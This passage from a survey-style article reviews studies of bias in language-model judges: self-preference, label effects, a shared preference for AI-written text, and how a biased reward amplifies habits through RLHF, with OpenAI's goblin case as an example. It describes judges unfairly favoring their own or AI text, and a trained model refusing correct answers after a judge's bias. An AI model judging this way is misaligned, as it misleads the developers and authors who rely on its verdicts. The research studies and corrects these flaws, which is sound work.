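The remaining cause is the *label effect*, in which the stated author changes the rating of an unchanged text. Panickssery and colleagues saw signs of this effect in 2024. When they swapped the authors' names on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences on one of the two datasets. On the other dataset, and with Llama 2 as the judge, the swap made no clear difference.

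Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed a cleaner test by removing the models' writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. The selections still differed enough by model that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

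Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But nearly every judge scored the best selections well. After the team adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Judges differed widely around that average, so an individual judge may still favor or disfavor its own selections.

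The team then took pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally and presented each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection did not significantly affect the rating. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own, but they did so in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labeled as another model's. Six judges did both.

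In a smaller experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised novelty ratings but lowered feasibility ratings, so general leniency doesn't fully explain the label's effect.

Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in the blind test. They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But perplexity depends heavily on wording, and all the selections drew on the same ready-made sentences, so the result has little bearing on how a judge treats ordinary prose, where wording differs between authors.

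Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed the identity of the judge instead of the label on the work. They asked GPT-4o to match each word in a list of positive and negative words with one of two model names. In the public chat interface, it nearly always matched the positive words with GPT and the negative words with its rival. Through the API, where the default instructions may not tell a model its name, its answers were close to chance.

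GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini 94 percent of the time when told that it was ChatGPT, but only 0.2 percent of the time when told that it was Gemini. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also shifted toward the identity it was given, though in one comparison it shifted only from favoring its own name to showing no clear preference.

The assigned identity also affected more practical judgments. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to a job candidate who had praised the model they identified as, or to a product built on it. The differences were often small. GPT-4o rated a security product 5.74 when the product used GPT and 5.62 when it used Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, GPT-4o rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88.

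Lehr and colleagues attribute these results to self-recognition, by which they mean a model's knowledge of its own name. They never asked a model to identify or grade its own writing. The results show that a name can bias a judge, but that bias can't explain a preference that appears when the judge sees no names.

### Matching corrections to causes

If these explanations are right, each correction should work against some causes and fail against others:

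| Correction | Stated identity | Self-recognition | Familiarity | Correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the author's name | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disguise the style | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use a judge from another family | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Use a panel from several families | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only errors that members don't share |

Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort, and it matters most when a prompt tells a judge that it is reviewing its own draft. Lehr and colleagues' results suggest also removing product and company names from the material, and any statement of the judge's identity from its instructions.

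Hiding names will help only a little in most evaluations, because the judges in most of these experiments already worked without them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this correction on medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked the same answer, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced this effect by about 8 percent. Chae and colleagues' label effect ran in the opposite direction, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Most of the medical judges' self-preference did not depend on being told who wrote each answer.

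A further correction is to disguise the answer's style. In the multiple-choice experiment, Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace just two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. When that answer was wrong and the rival's was right, judges chose the right answer more often after the change. For example, Mistral's Small model improved from 27 to 34 percent, and GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, improved from 61 to 64 percent. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and the same changes affected judges' choices much less when the answer came from another model.

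These gains are real but limited, since Mistral's model still chose its own wrong answer two times in three. The correction also made some judges less accurate overall. Across all pairs with one right answer, including those where the judge's own answer was right, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

The swap doesn't separate recognition from familiarity, because an unexpected synonym makes an answer harder both to recognize and to predict. In a test on programming problems, another model rewrote the judge's faulty program in a different style without changing what it did. Llama-3.3-70B then chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own 50 percent of the time, up from 39 percent, but Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 37 percent.

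Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge rewrite its rival's answer in its own words. Self-preference rose, though it should have nearly disappeared if style were the only cause. The judges also became better at identifying which answer had been theirs.

Mahbub and Feng propose that the judge now chose the answer it agreed with. The two answers still recommended different options, which a change of style can't hide, and the judge had already chosen one of those options when it answered the question itself. Their explanation also supports the suspicion that judges sometimes identify an answer as their own because they agree with it.

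Agreement explains why the bias survived, but it doesn't fully explain why it increased, since the judge had also agreed with its own answer before the rewrite. The differences in style may have been drawing some of the judge's attention away from the disagreement. Alternatively, the rewrite may have weakened the rival's reasoning, since the human quality check that Mahbub and Feng report covered the synonym swaps, not the rewrite.

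Style still mattered in a further test that paired the rival's option with the judge's own writing, and the judge's option with the rival's writing. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written themselves. The weaker judges showed no such effect. Style and agreement therefore both seem to contribute to self-favoring in the stronger judges, and disguising the style corrects only for style.

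A judge from another family can still favor models that resemble it, since the correlations Goel and colleagues found were not limited to models from the judge's own family. A developer can check for this resemblance in advance by measuring $\kappa$ between the judge and the model being trained, using questions with known answers. Comparing which companies made the two models is a poor substitute, because models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes.

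A low $\kappa$ may also help when stronger models are trained on labels from weaker ones. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger models improved more on tasks where they and the weaker models made different mistakes. The relationship was weaker but still present after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

A panel combines several judges, usually by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. This is because combining judges reduces a bias that only some of them have, but not one they all share. If one of five judges gives answer A an undeserved bonus of 10 points and the others give it none, the panel's average bonus is 2 points. If all five give A the same bonus, the average is still 10.

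The choice of panel members matters because a panel with three Qwen judges counts Qwen's preferences three times. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of their panel altered 18.5 percent of the outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each model family equal weight.

Majority voting has the same limit. If five judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, a majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. If each is still right 80 percent of the time, but they all make the same mistake on one question in ten and err independently on the rest, the majority will be right only about 89 percent of the time. Adding more judges who share those mistakes could not raise that figure above 90 percent.

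Disagreement between judges can't reveal the shared mistakes either, because the judges vote unanimously on those questions. A developer who sends only disputed cases to a human expert will miss them. To find them, the developer needs an external check on a random sample of the cases where the judges agree. The same is true of any taste that every judge shares.

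## Preference for AI-written work over human work

AI-favoring judgment is a bias toward AI-written text over comparable human text, and judge models from different companies may share it. Suppose GPT-4 wrote answer A to a question about bread and a person wrote answer B. A bias toward its own writing would not lead a Llama judge to prefer A, but a bias toward AI-written text would.

Models can also favor AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that models put an AI-related option in about 75 percent of their top-five lists of advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and that giving a job an AI-related title raised the salary they predicted by about 10 percent. This bias differs from a preference for AI-written work because it depends on what a text is about, so it could also benefit a person who writes about AI.

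### Choosing between human and AI descriptions

The best-known test of AI-favoring judgment borrows a design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive the same application under different names. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave a model two unlabeled descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked it to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review, or a film to buy. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B) wrote the AI descriptions and also made the choices, seeing each pair in both orders.

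The team tried to keep the content of each pair the same. For products, GPT-4 listed the facts in the human advertisement, leaving out the sales language, and the writing model worked from that list. For abstracts, the writing model received the rest of the paper and a length limit, because without the limit its abstracts ran two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year, so its summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

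To separate bias from merit, Laurito and colleagues had people make the same choices as the models. They counted as bias only how much more often the models chose the AI-written text than people did. They recruited 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, to compare human texts with texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing which came from a model.

| Item | AI text by | People chose AI text | Models chose AI text | Excess |
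|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

For products, the models' 53-point excess over people with GPT-4's advertisements combines two preferences. Both advertisements describe the same product, so someone who ignored style would pick each about half the time. The models picked GPT-4's advertisements 39 points more often than that, and people picked them 14 points less often. About a quarter of the excess therefore comes from people favoring the human advertisements.

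The human figures are also less certain than the table suggests, because people could answer that they had no preference, whereas the models had to choose. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version that covered only products and papers, gives the raw counts. People chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The
 paper reports that people preferred the AI abstract 60 percent of the time, which counts the undecided answers against the AI text. Without them the rate is 65 percent. If the published rates follow the same practice, the models' excess over the human rate for abstracts is several points too large. The same correction makes little difference for products.

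A bigger problem is that the hundreds of human choices about each type of item came from only six people. Another six might easily have moved the results for papers and films by ten points, though they would have needed very different tastes to close the 53-point gap for products. Laurito and colleagues (2024) treated the product result as clear and the paper result as inconclusive, because models might write better abstracts. They also observed that an abstract's style is a fair sample of the paper's writing. An advertisement's style is much weaker evidence about a product.

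### Bias, style or better writing

The journal PNAS published the 2025 version and later a critical letter by Yu (2025), *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Yu raised three objections. Nobody had told the models who wrote each text, so they may have responded to a style they favor rather than to AI authorship. Human descriptions, especially by amateurs, may be less polished even when their substance is the same. Models learn to imitate effective communication, so their preference might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

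The original team responded in *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They accepted that the models may respond to style, but argued that this is still an error, a "halo effect" in which the model treats the prose as evidence about the product. As for efficiency, they had included human choosers to check whether AI advertisements were simply more effective, in which case people should have chosen them too. They argued that an advantage only with AI readers is the problem they had set out to study.

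Yu's point about style mainly changes the explanation for the result, since a human seller still loses the sale. It also affects the remedy, because a seller can copy a style. The other two objections depend on how the models' choices compare with those of human judges. For products, better writing is unlikely to explain the models' preference unless the research assistants were unusually poor judges of advertisements. For abstracts and films, it could explain a good part of the preference, because people also tended to prefer GPT-4's text. Both sides agreed that the question needs larger and more varied groups of human judges.

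### A shared taste, with little sign of self-preference

Because the same five models wrote and chose the descriptions, the data can also show whether each model favored its own. This requires comparing each model's choices with those of the other models, since they may all pick one model's descriptions more often. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own advertisement over the human one 90 percent of the time and Llama's over the human one 75 percent of the time, while Llama picks GPT-4's 85 percent of the time and its own 70 percent. Both models pick GPT-4's advertisement 15 percentage points more often than Llama's, so neither shows a preference for its own work.

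Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated these effects using Laurito and colleagues' public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices. For each writer $i$ and chooser $j$, the analysis models the share of choices that went to the AI text as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a common level, $a_i$ is the appeal of the writer's text to every chooser, $b_j$ is the chooser's general leaning toward AI text, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is a chooser's extra preference for its own text. With five writers and five choosers, $\gamma$ equals the average of the five own-text shares minus the average of the other twenty shares. In the two-model example, both averages are 80 percent, so $\gamma$ is zero.

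The estimated premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films. The combined estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could produce a premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as the writer's own model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments gave a premium at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant. The models' shared preference for AI-written text was far larger, with all five choosing GPT-4's advertisements over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time.

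The failure to find a premium is evidence only against premiums large enough for the test to detect. Żatuchin estimated that the combined test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points and an 80 percent chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. A premium of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The film results alone provide almost no evidence, because the test had only a 42 percent chance of detecting a 5-point premium there. GPT-3.5 was especially inconsistent on films. When it judged GPT-4's summaries, it chose them between 54 and 70 percent of the time across runs of the same prompts.

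A tendency to pick whichever text comes first could also have hidden a premium. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this tendency from favoring either side, but it pulls the result toward 50 percent. When Llama judged its own advertisements, its choice depended on the order for 72 percent of the products, compared with an average of 26 percent when other models judged them. Llama's preference for its own advertisements therefore appeared almost 20 points weaker than the other models' preference for them. After Żatuchin removed the pairs decided by order, Llama's preference was 2 points stronger than theirs. The records allowed this check for only four of the fifteen combinations of writer and item type, though on average it left the premium unchanged.

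The analysis covers five models from before 2025, and only two share a developer, so it can't settle whether *family preference* exists in this setting. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on the company's business. Anyone can recompute the results from the public records.

The lack of a clear premium does not contradict the self-preference other researchers found on code and multiple-choice questions. In those tasks, a judge can repeat the mistake it made when writing the answer. This is less likely with two advertisements based on the same list of facts. Żatuchin applied the same formula to an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or a model-written one. The premium there was 14.8 points, but with only four models, the interval ran from almost zero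 to 30. A passage that a model writes to answer a question tends to match the answer it would give without the passage, so this agreement may explain the premium as well as style does.

The shared taste also appears in ratings of stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge rated unlabeled stories by people and several models. On several measures, including originality and creativity, it gave every AI-written story a perfect score, which differed greatly from human ratings. Such a judge overrates AI stories as a group and, worse, can't tell which of them is best.

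### Two peer-review studies that seem to disagree

Peer review is a harder test than advertisements because reviewers are supposed to look past the prose. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the whole process, starting with 100 human-written papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. An AI agent based on DeepSeek models then wrote papers from the same keywords. A second DeepSeek agent played three reviewers and an area chair, and scored all the papers.

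The AI-written papers won 66 percent of the pairings, lost 26 percent and tied 8 percent. With 6 out of 10 as the passing score, 78 percent of the AI papers and 49 percent of the human papers passed. Yet the average scores were only 0.28 points apart, at 6.21 for the AI papers and 5.94 for the human papers. The scores clustered around the passing mark, so a small bonus can change many decisions.

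Human annotators did not share this preference. Li and colleagues asked them to judge the 15 pairs in which the reviewer favored the AI paper most strongly, and they chose the human paper in 56.7 percent of cases and the AI paper in 33.3 percent. The sample was small and limited to the reviewer's most extreme verdicts, so it does not show that people preferred the human papers in general. But if the reviewer had been responding to quality, these verdicts should have been the easiest for people to agree with.

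To save time, the agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, which may also explain the AI papers' success. Real experiments often give messy or disappointing results, which predictions can avoid. The reviewer may have rewarded impressive findings without realizing that they were only predictions. This would be a serious failure, but not a preference for AI writing.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the research unchanged. When an AI model polished 40 percent of the text in a group of human papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is almost as large as the gap between human and AI papers in the main simulation. Some of the increase may reflect clearer writing, and some may be chance, since papers that start with low scores tend to do better on a second review. But scores also rose as the share of polished text increased,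 which is consistent with the reviewer favoring the AI model's style.

Self-preference could also have contributed, since DeepSeek models wrote and reviewed the papers. However, Li and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers, which suggests a preference shared across models. They also found that human papers tended to score lower when their abstracts had more negative terms, such as those about risks and limitations, which would matter in AI reviews of safety research.

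Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15 percent.

At first, AI-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 seemed to favor AI-assisted papers. They rated ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, but AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference of about 0.38 points remained after the team controlled for research area.

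Most of the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, the extra leniency was only 0.10 points, just short of statistical significance. They then sorted the papers into four quality bands, using one human review that they had set aside for this purpose. The extra leniency was not significant in any band.

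Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient toward all weak papers. Ratings in AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human reviews for the weakest papers, and nearly the same for good papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2 percent of the weakest band and 2.2 percent of the strongest.

Leniency toward weak papers can look like favoritism toward AI-assisted ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI-assisted reviews add half a point to weak papers and nothing to strong ones. If 80 percent of AI-assisted papers and 40 percent of other papers are weak, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2. The AI-assisted papers then seem to get a 0.2-point bonus, even though a weak paper gains the same half point whether or not it is AI-assisted.

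The controlled results don't rule out modest favoritism, because the four quality bands contained only 173, 66, 65 and 29 AI-assisted papers. One analysis comparing different papers did find extra leniency in the middle of the quality range, but the comparison within papers did not confirm it.

### How both results can be true

The simulated reviewer ranked AI papers above human papers more than twice as often as the reverse. General leniency can't easily explain this, because it narrows the gap between weak and strong papers but does not put the weak ones ahead. At the real conferences, AI-assisted papers still received lower ratings than other papers, even in AI-assisted reviews (4.78 compared with 5.37).

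The two studies compared different kinds of papers. In the simulation, a model wrote every sentence of the AI papers. In the conference data, people had presumably done most of the research behind the AI-assisted papers, and papers just below the 15 percent threshold counted as human. A preference that depends on the amount of AI text would be strong in the simulation and weak in the conference data, where large differences in quality could easily hide it. The polishing experiment supports this explanation.

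The reviewers differed as well. A person who uses AI to write a review can still choose the rating. To remove that person's influence, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of some of the same papers. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. Relative to human ratings, it was 0.63 points more generous to AI-assisted papers than to other papers in the general ICLR sample. But a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would produce a similar result, because people had rated the AI-assisted papers lower. Among accepted ICLR papers, where people had rated both groups about equally, GPT-4o was no more generous to the AI-assisted ones.

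Human restraint therefore can't fully explain the different findings. However, GPT-4o's ratings varied so little that a small bonus for style would have been hard to detect. The simulation is closer to how developers use judges in training, where models write the entire text and no person sets the score. The conference data are better evidence of how AI has affected real acceptance decisions so far.

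### When the judge knows that AI wrote the work

Judges that prefer AI text can also show a *label effect*, favoring text that is labeled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models compared literary passages. Both groups chose AI-written passages more often when the labels falsely credited them to a person than when the labels were correct.

From 2027, ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only this statement in 150 scientific papers submitted for review. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when it said AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference.

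Hiding the author's identity could therefore make AI-favoring judgment worse, since it would remove the penalty for AI authorship but not the preference for AI prose. None of these experiments measured both effects on the same texts, so it is unclear which is larger. Comparisons with purely human work may also become harder. Leysen and colleagues read the statements of 160 ICLR submissions, and none reported using no AI.

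### Why a different judge does not solve the problem

Switching to another judge model or using a panel of them cannot correct a preference that all the models share. In Laurito and colleagues' study, all five models chose advertisements written by GPT-4 more often than people did, by at least 41 percentage points.

In *Judging the Judges*, four of five models preferred answers with headings, bullet points and similar formatting more often than human readers did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The exact gaps are uncertain because the comparison used only 30 pairs of answers and two human readers, one of whom was the paper's first author.

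AI reviewers also favor confident wording. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a more confident and a more cautious style while keeping the content the same. Six reviewer models from five developers consistently rated the confident versions higher. The cautious versions were quite unnatural, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so the reviewers may have disliked heavy hedging more than they liked confidence.

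Having one model rewrite both texts in the same style might reduce the preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin cites Chen and colleagues' finding that this reduced self-preference by a third to a half, but the experiment did not test a preference for AI text over human text. A proper test would need blind human judgments of the same pairs, from many more than six people.

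## How a biased reward reinforces a model's own habits

Suppose a model ends 1 percent of its answers with an offer of more detail, as answer A did in the bread example, and the judge gives every such answer a small undeserved bonus. Training compares each answer with a group of others written for the same prompt, so answers with an offer score higher than otherwise equal answers without one. The model then makes offers slightly more often, so later groups contain more of them for the judge to reward.

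The loop starts slowly because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model already writes. When a habit appears in 1 percent of answers, about 15 percent of 16-answer groups contain it, and the bonus has no effect in the rest. When it appears in 30 percent of answers, nearly every group contains answers with and without the habit, so the bonus consistently reinforces it.

Self-preference matters here because it makes the judge's tastes and the model's habits more likely to match.

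### How far one round can move a habit

The penalty for drifting from a reference model, which was part of InstructGPT's training objective, limits the habit's growth. To find the model $\pi$ that maximizes the average of that objective over all answers to a prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

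$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. An answer's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Now let the judge add a bonus $b$ to every answer with the habit. If answers with and without it otherwise earn the same range of scores, everything except the bonus cancels, and the share $p$ of answers with the habit changes from $p_0$ to $p_1$ as follows:

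$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

With $b/\beta=0.5$, the odds grow by a factor of 1.65. A habit that appears in 1 percent of answers has odds of 1 to 99, so it rises to only 1.6 percent, while a habit at 30 percent rises to 41 percent. A weaker penalty allows a much larger increase. With the bread example's bonus of 0.41 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a single round could take the habit from 1 percent to more than a third of all answers. Training approaches these figures as limits, and a short run may stop well before reaching them.

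If the other scores differ, the factor $e^{b/\beta}$ becomes the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the habit, divided by the average over answers without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that under weak optimization, the difference in average reward decides whether a behavior grows, but under strong optimization, a few very high scores can reverse the direction of change. Suppose plain answers always score 1.1, while answers with an offer score 0 or 2 with equal chance. The offers have the lower average, and with a $\beta$ of 10 they become slightly rarer. With a $\beta$ of 0.5 their odds triple, because the answers that score 2 dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$.

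A habit can also spread through training when the original judge doesn't favor it, so its spread alone doesn't show that the judge did. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79 percent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the word 77 percent of the time, because better answers had usually contained it. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 percent to about 100 percent.

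### When the rounds add up

Developers often train a model in several rounds. If each round uses the last model as its reference, the odds grow by the same factor every time. If each round uses the original model as its reference, the best possible result never changes, however many rounds there are. With a 1 percent habit and $b/\beta=0.5$, the shares are:

| Rounds | Reference is the last model | Reference is the original model |
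|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 95% | 1.6% |

A habit compounds only if one round's gain carries over into the next round's reference model. This can happen when a developer updates the reference model between rounds. It can also happen through training data, when a developer returns to the original weights but first trains the new model to imitate the old one's answers, so the new reference model already has more of the habit. Continuing from the last model's weights is not enough if the penalty is still based on the original model, because that penalty pulls the habit's rate toward 1.6 percent.

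Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this condition in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a gushing mystical tone, and then trained them repeatedly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the newest model and the rejected one from the original, as if a judge always favored the newest model.

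The traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, when each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference. They mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its growth stopped after the second round. This difference fits the table well, but Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference model together, so their result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

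Other runs used plain imitation, where each new model copies the previous one's answers without any selection. Here $b=0$, so the formula predicts no growth. Traits mostly held steady or faded, and in a version that used free-form documents, they grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When a trait did grow under imitation, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of lucky emojis. DPO damaged the text less, though sentences became much shorter, so a developer is more likely to miss a habit that grows under DPO.

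The experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait and GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Their results agree with a theoretical paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), which proves that repeated retraining on reward-selected outputs raises the expected reward while its variance collapses, and that reusing real data in every round keeps the process stable. The real data plays a similar role to the original model in the table.

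### When the judge changes too

The bonus described so far is constant, as it would be with a frozen judge. In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own outputs, so its preferences as a judge can change along with its habits.

A simple case is a judge that favors text it finds predictable, which is the familiarity explanation of self-preference. Let the reward be $c\log\pi_n(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_n$ is the current model and $c$ is the strength of the taste. If the current model is also the reference, the earlier solution becomes

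$$\pi_{n+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_n(y\mid x)^{\,1+c/\beta}.$$

Raising every probability to a power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose there are two possible answers, one with the offer and one without, and $c/\beta=0.5$. If the answer with the offer starts at 60 percent, it reaches 96 percent after five rounds, compared with 81 percent if the original model had remained the judge. If it starts at 1 percent, it falls to 0.1 percent after one round.

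A judge's preference for familiar text can therefore reinforce a habit that is already common, but a rare habit needs some other advantage to spread, such as a link with quality or a separate bonus from the judge.

Updating the judge can also help if it learns from evidence that doesn't come from the model. For example, labels from a person who dislikes constant offers could turn the judge's bonus for them into a penalty. But new labels don't guarantee a correction. Hahm and colleagues found that repeating both the labeling and the training did not fix their problem without making the answers worse.

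### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented case of a habit growing in commercial models, OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures (*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI, 2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

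The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

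The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. OpenAI does not give the size of the bonus, so we can't apply the formula to this case.

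The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but over training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same percentage without them. The formula can't predict this because it treats each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that raises the score on one prompt can alter its answers to others.

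OpenAI then describes a loop like the one in this section. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. This makes the tic come even more naturally to the model. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

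OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, goblins and gremlins appeared in its output even more often than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

There is good evidence that the reward was biased and that the habit spread to other prompts. The evidence that fine-tuning examples carried the habit into GPT-5.5 is more circumstantial, because OpenAI reports no comparison run that removed only those examples. The case also shows that the habit was amplified, but not why the reward favored goblins. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to self-preference, or say whether a model, people or both had shaped the reward. Goblins may just have been common in answers that were good at being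 playful, much as "AI" was common in Hahm and colleagues' better answers.

### Which of a judge's tastes spread

Goblins are a matter of style, and style seems to spread especially easily. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". They varied the grader across 814 runs and tested the models on new questions.

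A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts "oxygen" as the gas in bread dough would probably teach the student that one mistake and little else. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

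Training also passed on a judge's bias against one kind of question, and the bias was more pronounced in the trained model. One judge, a version of OLMo, rejected 84 percent of a Llama model's correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 46 percent of those about present-day states. After training with this judge, the Llama model refused to answer 89 percent of the former-state questions that it had previously got right, but only 5 percent of the present-day ones.

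Very few verdicts can produce such a rule. The model correctly named the capital of a former state in only 12 of the 750 training questions. In one set-up, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers from accept to reject, and the model's refusal rate on new questions about former states rose from 5 to 90 percent. A developer who checks a judge's average accuracy could easily miss 12 bad verdicts in 750.

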